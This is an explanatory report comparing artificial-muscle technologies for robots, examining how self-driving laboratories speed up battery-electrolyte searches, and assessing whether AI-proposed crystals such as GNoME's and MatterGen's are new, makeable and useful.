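Researchers describe a muscle's movement as strain, the change in length as a percentage of the original length, and its pull as stress, the force per unit of cross-sectional area. A muscle needs both at once. *Robotic Artificial Muscles*, a review by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, reports that a piezoelectric crystal, which changes shape in an electric field, can reach a stress of 110 megapascals and an efficiency of 90%. But the crystal often changes length by only 0.1%, so it can't bend a knee without elaborate levers.

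**Shape-memory alloys** are metals, usually nickel and titanium, whose crystal structure changes with heat. A stretched wire shortens by a few per cent when current warms it. Zhang and colleagues rank these alloys first for stress and power density among the muscles they compare, but put their efficiency below 1.3%. At that efficiency, a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery like Figure's would yield at most 30 watt-hours of mechanical work. The wire also has to cool before it can lengthen again.

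**Twisted fibres** can be as simple as nylon fishing line twisted until it coils. Heat makes the fibre swell and untwist, which pulls the coils together. *Biomimetic Artificial Muscles Inspired by Nature's Volume-Change Actuation Mechanisms* (2025) reports contractions of more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues put the efficiency of coiled polymer fibres at 0.71 to 1.32%, about as low as that of the alloys, and note that the fibres respond slowly.

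**Pneumatic muscles** date from the 1950s, when the McKibben muscle helped people with polio move their limbs. It is a rubber tube inside a braided sleeve. Compressed air makes the tube swell, and the braid turns the swelling into a lengthwise pull. *Low Voltage Electrohydraulic Actuators for Untethered Robotics* (Gravert, Varini and colleagues, 2023) gives strains of 40 to 300% and puts the efficiency of soft fluid-driven muscles at about 3%. The 300% figure must include muscles that lengthen, since nothing can shorten by more than 100%.

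**Dielectric elastomers** are thin rubber films between stretchable electrodes. A voltage puts opposite charges on the electrodes, which attract each other and squeeze the film thinner and wider. These muscles produce large movements fairly quickly and efficiently. But many need a rigid frame to keep the film stretched, and most need high voltages, although one robotic insect a few millimetres across works below 500 volts.

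**Electrohydraulic muscles**, also called HASELs, are plastic pouches of oil with electrodes on part of each side. When charged, the electrodes pull together and push the oil to the other end of the pouch, making the pouch bulge and shorten. In *Stretchable Electrohydraulic Artificial Muscle for Full Motion Ranges in Musculoskeletal Antagonistic Joints* (2024), a row of eight pouches at 8,000 volts pulls with up to 16.3 newtons or shortens by up to 18 millimetres, about 11% of the pouches' combined length. It can't do both at once because its pull weakens as it shortens.

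| Muscle | Strain | Force or stress | Speed | Efficiency | Voltage | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammalian muscle | 20–40% | – | Up to 500% of length per second | – | – | – |
| Shape-memory alloy | A few per cent | Highest stress in Zhang and colleagues' comparison | Limited by cooling | Below 1.3% | Low | – |
| Twisted fibre | Over 30% | – | Slow | 0.7–1.3% | Low | – |
| Pneumatic | From 40% | High | Fast | About 3% | None in the muscle | Long, but no figure |
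| Dielectric elastomer | Large | – | Fairly fast | About 20% | Usually thousands of volts | – |
| Electrohydraulic | 15–24% | 18–45 newtons | Up to about 970% of length per second | About 20% | 6,000–10,000 volts | Thousands to over a million cycles |

A dash means the sources give no figure. The 20% is Gravert and colleagues' estimate for electrostatic muscles in general, and individual designs vary widely.

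### What the figures for bare muscle leave out

Published power-to-weight ratios often cover only the part that contracts. Zhang and colleagues count the whole system for fluid-driven muscles and coiled fibres, but only the active material for shape-memory alloys and dielectric elastomers. They also warn that a compressor or air supply lowers a pneumatic muscle's effective power-to-weight ratio.

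High-voltage muscles need electronics that can weigh more than the muscles. Gravert and colleagues describe a ten-channel, 10,000-volt supply that is the size of a smartphone, weighs 250 grams and costs $1,200. It is an estimated 37% efficient at full load and 7% at low load. With this supply, a muscle that is 20% efficient would turn about 7% of the battery's energy into movement at full load and 1.4% at low load, the latter being close to the figure for a heated wire.

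A walking robot has to carry its power supply and battery as well as its muscles. A laboratory test that leaves the power supply on the bench can therefore make a muscle look much stronger than it would be in a robot.

### The muscle-driven leg of 2024

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany built the best-known electrohydraulic limb. *Electrohydraulic musculoskeletal robotic leg for agile, adaptive, yet energy-efficient locomotion* (Buchner, Fukushima and colleagues, 2024) describes the 225-gram leg, which is made of carbon-fibre tubes with 3D-printed joints. Four packs of oil-filled pouches bend and straighten the hip and knee through tendons of fishing line. The leg hung from a rotating boom, which kept it upright and carried the cables.

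The leg, driven by artificial muscles, jumped 128 millimetres, about 40% of its own height, and hopped over grass, sand and rocks while the computer repeated a single pattern of voltages. A motor-driven leg normally needs sensors and constant corrections to cross such ground. The muscles could also act as sensors, because their ability to store charge changes as they shorten. When the leg caught on an obstacle, the controller detected this change and switched to a movement that freed it.

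During repeated squats, the muscle leg used 0.306 watts, while a motor-driven leg of the same size and weight used 25.3 watts. To hold a raised position, the muscle leg used 0.0094 watts and the motor-driven leg used 17 watts, because charged pouches stay contracted with almost no current, while a motor needs a continuous current.

But the motor-driven leg had no gears. Buchner and colleagues chose a direct drive to match the muscles' weight and responsiveness, and they acknowledge that geared legs are probably more efficient. If all 17 watts were heat from the coils, a 9:1 gearbox would cut them by a factor of 81, to about 0.2 watts. The motor-driven leg would then use about 20 times as much power as the muscle leg to stand still, instead of 1,800 times as much.

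The muscle-driven leg could lose even that advantage if it carried its own electronics. The smartphone-sized power supply uses about 0.25 watts per muscle to keep idle muscles discharged. For the leg's four muscle packs, that adds up to 1 watt, five times the power the geared motor is estimated to use to hold its position. Better electronics could change this result, but the published comparison doesn't show that a self-contained muscle robot would save energy.

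Buchner and colleagues list other limits. They compared energy use only in squats, not in fast running. There were no circuits yet to recover the energy that returns when the leg sinks. The electrodes were exposed, and jumping could require enough current at high voltage to be dangerous.

The team also reports that the muscles do only 7.4 joules of work per kilogram in each contraction. Lifting a 60 kg humanoid out of a 30-centimetre squat takes about 176 joules, so the robot would need 24 kg of these muscles for that one movement, and more to bend its legs again. A motor doesn't have this limit, because it can keep turning throughout the movement.

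### Lower voltages and better fibres

A muscle can work at a lower voltage if it stores more charge per volt. The energy in a pouch is ½CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge stored per volt. Capacitance rises with the electrical permittivity of the insulating film and falls with its thickness. Switching from a 15-micrometre polyester film with a permittivity of 3.3 to a 5-micrometre film with a permittivity of 40 should cut the required voltage about sixfold.

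Gravert and colleagues, from the same ETH laboratory as the leg, tried this with a ferroelectric polymer, a plastic whose internal charges shift strongly in an electric field. Their muscle matched ordinary electrohydraulic muscles at voltages 4.9 to 6.6 times lower. At 1,100 volts it averaged 50.5 watts per kilogram, about the same as mammalian muscle. Cheap, small transistors can switch voltages in this range and use roughly a hundredth the power of the older components.

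The film's permittivity drops from about 40 to 10 in strong fields, so the muscle pulls with less force at full voltage than the simple formula predicts. The film also regularly broke down electrically in fields well below what it should withstand, possibly because of manufacturing defects. An outer plastic layer seals the resulting holes and keeps the muscle mostly working.

All About Industries' *Artificial muscles* (2025) describes a 45-gram gripper that carries its own power supply. The battery and supply make up a third of that weight. The gripper can hold on to a smooth object firmly enough to support its own weight. This shows that the gripper's artificial muscles can work without a cable, but a robot hand in a factory has to lift far more than 45 grams.

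Many earlier electrohydraulic muscles also could not hold a position, because they lost their pull after a short time under constant voltage. Eurasia Review's *Stable And Efficient Robotic Artificial Muscles Built Upon New Material Combinations* (2023) reports that researchers in Austria and Italy found a plastic film that keeps the force steady, and then a simple model for choosing other material combinations.

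In 2026 a team from MIT and the Polytechnic University of Bari reported a pneumatic-style muscle that needs no compressor. *Electrofluidic fiber muscles* (Afsar, 2026) describes fibres 2 millimetres thick, made of thin McKibben tubes and a pump with no moving parts. The pump injects charge into a liquid, and the resulting ions drag the liquid along. Two muscles share each closed circuit, so one relaxes as the other contracts. *A new type of electrically driven artificial muscle fiber* (MIT News) explains that the fibres need pressure from the start, because vapour bubbles would otherwise form at the pump and could damage it.

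The fibres deliver 50 watts per kilogram, contract by 20% and respond in 0.3 seconds. One bundle lifted 4 kg, 200 times its own weight, by 30 millimetres. That is 1.2 joules from 20 grams of muscle, or about 59 joules per kilogram, eight times the figure for the 2024 leg. At that output, the humanoid in the squat would need about 3 kg of muscle instead of 24. But 150 bundles would have to work together, far more than the demonstrations used.

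Heat-driven muscles are improving too. Popular Science's *Scientists created artificial, life-like muscles for humanoid robots* reports on a rubbery fibre from the University of Pennsylvania with a copper coil inside. The coil heats the fibre, and its electrical resistance shows how far the fibre has contracted, so the controller can stop it partway. Robot fingers with these fibres pressed piano keys at different strengths. Techno-Science's *Des muscles artificiels qui se contractent avec force dans des conditions 'humaines'* describes a polymer from Donghua University in Shanghai that contracts at about 42 °C. It produces a stress of 6.4 megapascals when it can't move, and its length changes by 79% when it carries no load. The material is still experimental, and its durability is unknown.

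### Britain's bet on robot hands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, includes artificial muscles in its robot dexterity programme. ARIA started the programme because it believes robot bodies have fallen behind AI. The University of Bristol gave the programme's budget as £52 million in 2025. ARIA's *Robot Dexterity* now lists the budget as £88.5 million, while the figure in the agency's list of projects is £94 million.

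The funded teams include at least three artificial muscle developers: Artimus Robotics and Elysium Robotics from the United States, and Pliantics from Denmark. Artimus makes electrohydraulic muscles and is building a hand with the University of Bristol. In ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on*, Artimus co-founder Nick Kellaris claims a tenfold increase in force per weight since the project began. Artimus Robotics (2026) claims that its newest muscles deliver more than twice the mechanical output of the previous generation and are fully enclosed for safer contact. Both performance claims come from the company and may be measured from different starting points.

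If the tenfold gain is real and also applies to the 2024 leg's muscles without shortening their stroke, the humanoid would need about 2.4 kg of muscle to stand up. But Artimus is looking for partners to test its muscles in robot hands, which suggests it sees hands as the nearer market. It is also working with an ARIA partner to speed up slow manufacturing steps.

ARIA's new funding is meant to turn components into complete systems that work in the field. ARIA is also asking for proposals on benchmarks and common standards, which could help buyers compare artificial muscles with motors. That comparison is difficult while each laboratory chooses its own load, voltage and definition of weight.

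### Where muscles could win, and where motors probably won't lose

Hands are the most promising use for artificial muscles, because a hand has many joints in a small space and motors are hard to pack closely together. Vito Cacucciolo, one of the leaders of the fibre project, points out that fibres can spread through a limb instead of concentrating weight near a joint. Electrohydraulic muscles use almost no energy while holding an object still. The muscles are also quiet and soft, which suits artificial limbs, assistive clothing and robots that touch people. Electrostatic muscles need no magnets, so they use no rare-earth metals.

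Engineers can also get some of these benefits from motors. *QDD-MM* (2026) describes an open-source module in which a quasi-direct-drive motor pulls a wire, much as a muscle pulls a tendon. The module also serves as part of the robot's frame and can pull in different directions. It still has the weight and heat of a motor, but it uses a commercial actuator and ordinary electronics.

Motors are also easier to control, because torque rises almost in proportion to current. The pull of an electrohydraulic muscle depends on its voltage and how far it has already contracted, and the 2024 leg's muscles didn't respond below a threshold of up to 3,000 volts. *What is an artificial muscle?* (Higueras-Ruiz, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2022) found that soft actuators often match biological muscle in power and efficiency, but that control, onboard energy and temperature remain serious problems. Three years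 later, *Biomimetic Artificial Muscles* still listed durability, energy efficiency and control as challenges.

How long artificial muscles last may determine whether they suit walking robots. A leg that takes one stride a second completes a million cycles in 278 hours, or about 35 eight-hour shifts. Buchner and colleagues say the best electrohydraulic muscles can exceed a million cycles, but some designs last only thousands. An industrial robot would need muscles that last many times longer, or that workers can replace cheaply.

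Motors have also been produced industrially for more than a century, and they have established suppliers, tests and repair methods. A new muscle has to beat a part that is already cheap and still improving. Circuitnet's *Muscle-Powered Robotic Leg More Efficient than Conventional Ones* presents electrohydraulic muscles as unlikely to be used in heavy construction machinery but more promising for grippers. heise online's *Researchers develop electrofluidically powered muscles for quiet robots* describes the quiet electric muscles that preceded the new fibres it reports as too weak to move a humanoid's heavy limbs quickly enough.

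### What AI has added so far

Computer-guided design has most clearly improved the shape of artificial muscles rather than their material. ETH Zurich's *Real Muscles Let Tiny Robots Jump, Swim, and Grasp* describes tiny actuators grown from mouse muscle cells on a soft gel. An algorithm searched in simulation for the arrangement of muscle and gel that would produce the most movement. The researchers then built the designs it found and fed their measurements back into the simulation. The actuators moved up to eleven times as far as earlier ones with a similar amount of muscle. But they are only 1.5 centimetres long, and the living cells have to stay in a nutrient solution.

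ARIA also funds several projects that use algorithms to design robot hands together with their control software. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania may later use AI to coordinate large groups of artificial muscles, but they did not use it in their published experiments.

Finding better materials is an obvious way for AI to help. In ARIA's *New material systems for HASEL actuators* (2025), Kellaris says developers have mostly used off-the-shelf films optimised for capacitors, and sees enormous potential in films made for muscles. A good film would need high permittivity, resistance to electrical breakdown and the ability to survive millions of bends. A computer can estimate permittivity for many candidate polymers before anyone makes them. Breakdown is harder to predict because it can start at a speck of dust or a manufacturing flaw, and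 only repeated bending will show how long a film lasts.

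## How do self-driving laboratories search for better batteries, and how much faster are they?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results, and machines carry it out. In published comparisons, the software typically needs about a sixth as many experiments as choosing at random. Its advantage over a skilled chemist is less certain. The saving in calendar time is often much smaller than the saving in experiments, because test cells still take weeks or months to age.

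Battery researchers have mostly used these laboratories on electrolytes. An early example is Clio, a custom-built robot at Carnegie Mellon University that worked with water-free electrolytes, the type used in lithium-ion cells. *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation* (Dave, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes connecting Clio to software that planned the experiments.

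### One loop, step by step

BRINE is a low-cost self-driving laboratory at the University of Arizona, built around a commercial pipetting robot. Ramezani, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *BRINE*, used it to look for salt solutions that conduct ions well. Each loop takes five or six minutes:

1. The software chooses how much of each stock solution to use.
2. The robot dispenses those volumes into a small well, changing its pipette tip each time, and mixes them by sucking the liquid in and out.
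3. The robot lowers two platinum strips into the liquid, and an instrument measures the electrical resistance between them three times.
4. The robot washes the strips in water and ethanol, and a small fan dries them.
5. The software calculates the conductivity, adds it to a statistical model and chooses the next mixture.

The calculation in the last step is simple:

conductivity = d ÷ (A × R)

Here d is the gap between the strips, A is their area and R is the measured resistance. The result is in siemens per metre.

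BRINE first tested 114 mixtures of four common salts in about 10 hours. It then spent about 12 hours testing 120 mixtures for zinc batteries, each containing a required minimum of zinc chloride, though the abstract gives a total of under 20 hours for both searches. The first search reached 85% of its eventual best result by the 13th mixture.

The best of the four-salt mixtures conducted 32.1 siemens per metre, slightly less than the roughly 33 the team measured for plain potassium chloride, one of the ingredients. The system probably couldn't test the pure solution, because the robot's minimum dose put a little of every salt into each mixture. BRINE showed that the loop works without supervision, but its mixtures contain water and no lithium, so they wouldn't work in the lithium-ion packs that robots carry.

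### How the software picks the next mixture

Most of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model gives each untested mixture a predicted result and an uncertainty, and a rule combines the two into a score. One common rule is:

score = prediction + k × uncertainty

A larger k makes the software explore more. Suppose the best mixture so far conducts 20 siemens per metre, k is 1.2, and three mixtures remain:

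| Mixture | Prediction | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, similar to the best one so far | 21 | 1 | 22.2 |
| B, unlike anything tested | 19 | 4 | 23.8 |
| C, similar to a poor one | 15 | 2 | 17.4 |

The software tests B first because B has a better chance of turning out excellent, even though its predicted conductivity is lower than A's. If B conducts only 17, the model then predicts lower values for mixtures like B, with less uncertainty, and the software tests A next. If k had been 0.5, A would have scored 21.5 and B 21, so the software would have tested A first.

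BRINE used a rule of this type, with k set to 1.2 in the first half of each search and 2.0 in the last fifth. In between, it tested mixtures close to the best ones it had found. It found the best zinc mixture in the more exploratory last fifth.

Several kinds of model can estimate the uncertainty. BRINE uses many decision trees fitted to the same results, and the uncertainty is high where the trees' predictions differ. Another common choice, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar mixtures give similar results, so its uncertainty is higher for mixtures less like those already tested.

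### What an acceleration factor counts

Researchers measure the benefit of such software with two ratios:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs ÷ experiments the algorithm needs

enhancement factor = algorithm's best result after n experiments ÷ reference method's best result after n experiments

The acceleration factor depends on a target that both methods have to reach. If random choice takes 60 experiments to find a mixture that conducts 25 siemens per metre and the algorithm takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6. If random choice reaches only 20 siemens per metre in its first 10 experiments, the enhancement factor at that point is 1.25.

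*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies with 63 benchmarks across materials science. It compared how many experiments self-driving labs and a reference method, usually random sampling, needed to reach the same result. The labs needed 1.3 to 100 times fewer experiments, with a median of 6. This acceleration factor was also 6 in one search for conductive electrolytes. For longer battery cycle life, the review's main table lists factors of 2 and 5 from replayed data and 15 from a computer model. The acceleration factor tended to rise with the number of ingredients or settings that varied, because random sampling is inefficient in a large search space. The labs' advantage in the quality of results after the same number of experiments peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then slowly shrank.

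A search can have a high acceleration factor but produce only a small practical gain. In one experiment on the toughness of printed structures, the acceleration factor was 18 or 56, depending on the chosen target, but the algorithm's best structure was only about 20% better than the reference (an enhancement factor of about 1.2).

The median of 6 probably also overstates the speedup. Only seven of the 33 acceleration factors in the review's main table come from real experiments run side by side. Another 19 come from replaying old data, and seven from computer models. The review examined 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, and only about 40% measured their performance against anything. Researchers with disappointing results have less reason to publish such a comparison.

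### Algorithms against chemists

Random choice is a weak baseline if a chemist already knows which mixtures are likely to fail, but few studies compare algorithms with people. In a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10, an acceleration factor of about 1.3. The problem had only one variable, which left little room for the algorithm to do better.

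A harder test compared 50 expert chemists with an algorithm on recorded data from a chemical reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the 15th the algorithm had overtaken them on average. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

Experts don't always beat random choice, though. The review's table lists an electrolyte benchmark of "random search vs. human" with a factor of 1.3. If this row names the faster method first, as the other rows do, random choice needed fewer experiments than the person. So there is no reliable way to convert a factor of 6 over random choice into a factor over an expert.

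The chemists' early lead matters for batteries because slow tests may leave time for only a few rounds of experiments. Having an expert choose the algorithm's first experiments could combine the advantages of both.

### Why six times fewer tests can save only a third of the time

Suppose a cell takes six weeks to test and a laboratory has 32 test channels, each of which holds one cell. Random choice needs 192 cells to find a good electrolyte, so the search takes six rounds of testing, or 36 weeks. The algorithm needs only 32 cells, so its acceleration factor is 6. But if the laboratory tested all 32 at once, the algorithm would have no results to learn from. If it tests them in four batches of eight, the search takes 24 weeks, which is only 1.5 times faster than random choice.

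With 192 channels, random choice would finish in six weeks, well before the algorithm. It would use six times as many cells, but a company in a hurry might accept that. BRINE, by contrast, has a single pair of platinum strips and must measure mixtures one at a time, so running a sixth as many experiments takes about a sixth of the time.

Faster robots don't remove the wait either. KAIST, a South Korean university, and LG Energy Solution, which funded the work, built a robot that makes coin cells, the button-sized batteries used in laboratory tests. *ALBATROSS* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot mixes an electrolyte, assembles a cell and starts the test in about four minutes. It works inside a sealed box of argon gas because air and moisture would ruin the lithium.

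The test takes about six days, with two slow opening cycles of 20 hours each followed by 50 cycles of about two hours each. With 48 channels, the robot can test up to 240 cells a month. Assembling a full batch takes about 200 minutes, so instant assembly would shorten the process by only about 2%. If the test ran for 1,000 two-hour cycles, monthly output would fall from 240 cells to about 17.

Lee and colleagues say long-term testing is the main bottleneck and want AI models that can predict a cell's life from short tests. People still choose what their robot tests, so it isn't yet a self-driving laboratory, but the team plans to add AI for that step.

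The robot's cells also varied less in capacity than handmade ones, by about 1.3% compared with 2.3%. This consistency helps the software too. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, random variation in the results sharply increased the number of experiments needed in the most complicated searches.

### What quick tests can find

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States ran more than 6,000 experiments in five months on chemicals for flow batteries. These batteries store energy in liquids, which they keep in tanks and pump through a cell. This design suits power grids but would be far too bulky for a walking robot. *High-Throughput Experiments and AI Reveal Stability Limits in Battery Chemicals*, an Argonne press release republished by Technology Networks, says the same work would have taken five to eight years by traditional methods.

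That would make the robots 12 to 19 times faster, although this is the laboratory's own estimate. Most of the speedup came from testing many samples at once. A robot filled plates with 384 wells each, and instruments tracked how quickly the liquid in each well changed colour as the charged molecules broke down. Algorithms saved more time by choosing which solvents to test, so the team could characterise 540 solvents by sampling only a third of them.

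Only three solvents clearly beat the starting one. The charged molecules attacked most of the others in much the same way, which suggests a basic limit on how stable these batteries can be. This finding could save other researchers years of looking for a solvent that may not exist, but faster experiments can't produce a better material if the chemistry doesn't allow one.

Quick tests also measure only part of what a battery needs. High conductivity helps a cell deliver power, but it doesn't show whether the electrolyte will slowly react with the electrodes. Finding that out requires building a cell and charging it repeatedly.

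### Searches that wait for cells to age

In *Accelerating aqueous electrolyte design with automated full-cell battery experimentation and Bayesian optimization*, Yik, Hvarfner and colleagues (2025) used a robot that assembled complete coin cells and repeatedly charged and discharged them. Software used the results to choose the next electrolyte from mixtures of four solvents and two lithium salts, with some water. According to Lee and colleagues, an early version of the robot built a cell about every two and a half minutes, and the upgraded version has 56 test channels.

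Cells with the best electrolyte returned at least 94% of the charge put into them. If the other 6% were a permanent loss of capacity, a cell would fall below 80% of its original capacity in four cycles. Some of that charge probably went into splitting water instead, a side reaction that the new solvents reduced. In either case, the electrolyte is far from ready for use in a commercial battery.

Ma, Kumar and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago searched a much larger space in *Active learning accelerates electrolyte solvent screening for anode-free lithium metal batteries*. They began with 58 results from their own laboratory and a virtual list of a million candidate electrolytes, built from molecules in public databases. An anode-free cell starts with bare copper where the anode would be, and lithium from the cathode coats the copper during the first charge. This saves weight and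 volume but leaves no spare lithium to replace what side reactions consume.

The software proposed about ten electrolytes in each of seven rounds, and the team built and cycled real cells with them. Four solvents performed about as well as the best existing electrolytes. The team tested only about 70 of the million candidates, so there may be many better ones among the rest. In the paper's peer review file, one reviewer of the first version questioned the selection and quality of the training data.

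In an article by the University of Chicago's school of molecular engineering, Kumar says each experiment takes weeks to months. If each round took one month, seven rounds would take seven months, however quickly the software chose what to test.

*Deep active learning and knowledge transfer for rapid discovery* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a search can slow down as it succeeds. The team, which includes a co-author at the battery company SES AI, looked for electrolytes for lithium-metal cells. Each recipe used one of four salts at one of three concentrations, one of 15 pairs of solvents, and either one of three additives or none, which gives 4 × 3 × 15 × 4 = 720 recipes.

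Swapping a single ingredient can drastically change how long these cells last, so a model based on the assumption that similar recipes give similar results predicts poorly. The team added a neural network that learns from the data which recipes behave alike. To fill 32 test channels at once, the software repeatedly drew a random set of predictions consistent with the results so far and picked the recipe with the best predicted result in each set.

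The first round tested 32 cells with randomly chosen recipes, which lasted 41.9 cycles on average. The software chose the recipes for the next three rounds, which averaged 60.7, 87.7 and 125.1 cycles. The threefold increase shows that the software learned to avoid poor recipes. It doesn't mean that the best recipe lasts three times as long as the previous best, although the top five outlasted comparable published electrolytes. The team also says it used 4.4% of the resources of an exhaustive search, but such a search would test all 720 recipes five times each, which few laboratories would attempt.

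Each cycle took eight hours, and the average cell lasted 14 days in the first round and 42 days in the last. If each round had ended when its average cell failed, the four rounds would have taken 15 weeks. The best cells lasted longer than average, and the team also spent days drying and mixing the ingredients.

What the team learned carried over to other problems. The team used it to choose five more complex recipes from 5,400 candidates without further training experiments. Four averaged about 200 cycles, while the fifth failed early. In tests of full cells with a nickel-rich cathode, cells using the first eight recipes kept 58% of their capacity after 100 cycles, and those using the five chosen in the next round kept 84%. After the team added two newly published molecules, cells using one recipe kept 83% after 250 cycles. These results are promising for lithium metal, but Amprius already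 sells a silicon-anode cell rated for 700 full cycles.

| Work | What it measured | Time for one result | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramezani and colleagues | Conductivity | 5–6 minutes | 234 mixtures |
| Lee and colleagues | Capacity and resistance of coin cells | About 6 days | Up to 240 cells a month |
| Ma and colleagues | Capacity kept after cycling | Weeks to months | About 70 electrolytes |
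| Hong and colleagues | Cycles until failure | 2–6 weeks on average | 128 cells |

### From a coin cell to a robot's battery

Coin cells can make an electrolyte look better than it would in a commercial cell. In Hong and colleagues' full cells, the lithium foil was 50 micrometres thick, enough to store about five times as much charge as the cathode. Side reactions could therefore use up a lot of lithium before the cell lost capacity. Each cell also held roughly 60 milligrams (50 microlitres) of electrolyte for about 8.5 milligrams of cathode coating.

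A robot's battery can't carry that much surplus lithium and electrolyte without losing most of its weight advantage. When engineers remove the surplus, side reactions wear the cell out sooner, and the recipe that performed best in coin cells may no longer be the best. Each of these coin cells also stores only about 1.6 milliamp-hours, while the Unitree G1's pack is rated at 9,000. Large cells have many layers of electrode, which trap heat and gas, a problem that may never show up in a coin cell.

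Ma notes that AI models usually evaluate battery components on a single factor, typically related to cycle life, whereas a commercial electrolyte must also meet other criteria, such as safety and cost. A search could score several properties at once, but each property needs its own test.

Electrodes are harder to search automatically than electrolytes. A robot can mix a new liquid electrolyte in minutes, but to try a new cathode material, someone usually has to bake it, grind it into powder, mix it with carbon and a binder, coat it onto metal foil, and then dry and press the foil. The result depends on particle size and coating thickness as well as chemistry. Lee and colleagues' robot uses ready-made electrode discs, and Hong and colleagues bought their cathodes already coated. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, automates the baking of new inorganic powders, but the powders must still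 be mixed, coated, dried and pressed to make electrodes.

Bayesian optimisation also works on solids, including the metal films and concrete in the benchmarks that Adesiji and colleagues collected. The obstacle to automating the search for better electrodes is the machinery for making and testing them. A new electrode can also require a new electrolyte, because a liquid that is stable next to lithium may react with the cathode. Improving both together therefore requires a much larger search.

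### The weeks before the first experiment

Setting up a robot can take longer than a quick search. *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes this problem with Big Kahuna, a robot the US government laboratory uses to study battery materials. A scientist who knows the experiment and an engineer who knows the robot can spend weeks turning the goal into exact instructions.

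AutoLabs, a program built on an OpenAI language model, now does that translation. In the laboratory's tests, it produced working instructions for five tasks, from mixing two chemicals to a reaction with several heating and stirring steps. The tests did not measure whether AutoLabs could find better batteries. PNNL says robots allow 5 to 10 times as many experiments as would be practical by hand.

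How much time this saves depends on how long the following test takes. BRINE's two searches took about a day of robot time, so three weeks of set-up would have made up nearly the whole project. Before a 15-week ageing search like Hong and colleagues', eliminating three weeks of set-up would shorten the total by only a sixth.

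## Are the materials that AI proposes new, makeable and useful?

AI programs have proposed hundreds of thousands of crystals that ought to be stable. When chemists try to make them, many never form, and some that do are already known. In one 2026 test of 34 predictions, only three new compounds formed with a predicted structure. AI can propose materials very quickly, but there is little evidence so far that useful ones arrive sooner.

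The searches in the previous section were mostly for mixtures of known liquids and salts. Battery cathodes, magnets and many solid electrolytes are crystals, in which atoms repeat in a regular pattern. If it can exist, a new crystal could have properties that no known material has.

### How a computer judges whether a crystal is stable

Researchers calculate a proposed crystal's energy and compare it with the energy of whatever else the same atoms could form. The usual method, density functional theory, estimates the energy from how the electrons are arranged. The results are in milli-electronvolts (meV) per atom. Thermal energy at room temperature is about 25 meV.

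Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy of −400 meV per atom, where the pure elements count as zero. A program proposes a new crystal, A₃B. The same atoms could form AB and leftover A, with half the atoms in each:

½ × (−400) + ½ × 0 = −200 meV per atom

If A₃B has an energy of −230 meV, it is 30 meV below the mixture and should be stable. At −180 meV, it is 20 meV above the mixture and should tend to break down. The lowest energies available at every ratio of A to B form a boundary called the convex hull, and the crystal's energy above the hull in the second case is 20 meV.

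These calculations are slow, so machine-learning models trained on earlier results often estimate the energy first. *Matbench Discovery*, a benchmark for such models, reports that even an accurate model can wrongly classify many unstable crystals as stable. Most candidates lie close to the hull, where a small error in the estimated energy can change the classification.

The calculation also describes a crystal at absolute zero, with each element in its own positions. In real crystals, similar elements often share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. Heat favours disorder. At 1,000 °C, mixing two elements at random in equal numbers lowers the free energy by about 76 meV per mixed atom (Boltzmann's constant × temperature × ln 2). A crystal calculated to be stable by only 30 meV can therefore be less stable than a disordered version of itself.

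Screening by distance from the hull can also miss crystals that exist. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues point out in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) that the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, lists 21 forms of silica within 10 meV of the hull, but cristobalite, a common form, is not among them.

### How a model proposes a crystal

GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, screens a huge number of possible crystals. Neural networks estimate which are stable, and density functional theory calculations check the best candidates. *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery* (Khan, 2026) reports that this produced 2.2 million structures, of which about 381,000 should be stable.

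Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals to have a property the user specifies, such as stiffness or magnetism. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and removes the randomness step by step until a plausible crystal remains. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) used it to propose crystals of hafnium, zirconium and oxygen. The researchers asked for energies around 100 meV above the hull because the electrically useful form of hafnium oxide is less stable than the ordinary one.

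Microsoft trained MatterGen on about 608,000 crystals. According to Khan, its proposals were more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those of earlier generators. "New" here means that software found no match in a database. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) looked at MatterGen crystals that matched nothing in the training data, even after swapping elements. One was a training crystal with a single nickel atom missing, and another was two training crystals stacked together. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how common near-copies are.

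### DeepMind's 381,000 crystals

DeepMind's researchers said GNoME had expanded the number of known stable materials by an order of magnitude. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) replied that a proposed material should be new, credible and useful, and they found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

The two chemists picked ten entries at random from the list of stable structures and found a known counterpart for every one. One crystal, made of hafnium, zirconium, niobium, iridium and nitrogen, looked complex because the software gave each element its own positions. Hafnium and zirconium are so alike that they would almost certainly share positions, and niobium would probably share them too. That would make the crystal a variant of a known compound of zirconium, iridium and nitrogen.

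Ten entries is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of the whole list had known counterparts, the chance of all ten having one would be less than 5%. A counterpart isn't always the same compound, though, and Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed by one new composition in a known family of alloys.

They also counted 41,667 entries (11% of the list) that contain highly radioactive or extremely scarce elements, such as actinium and plutonium, and nobody will build a motor or battery from these materials.

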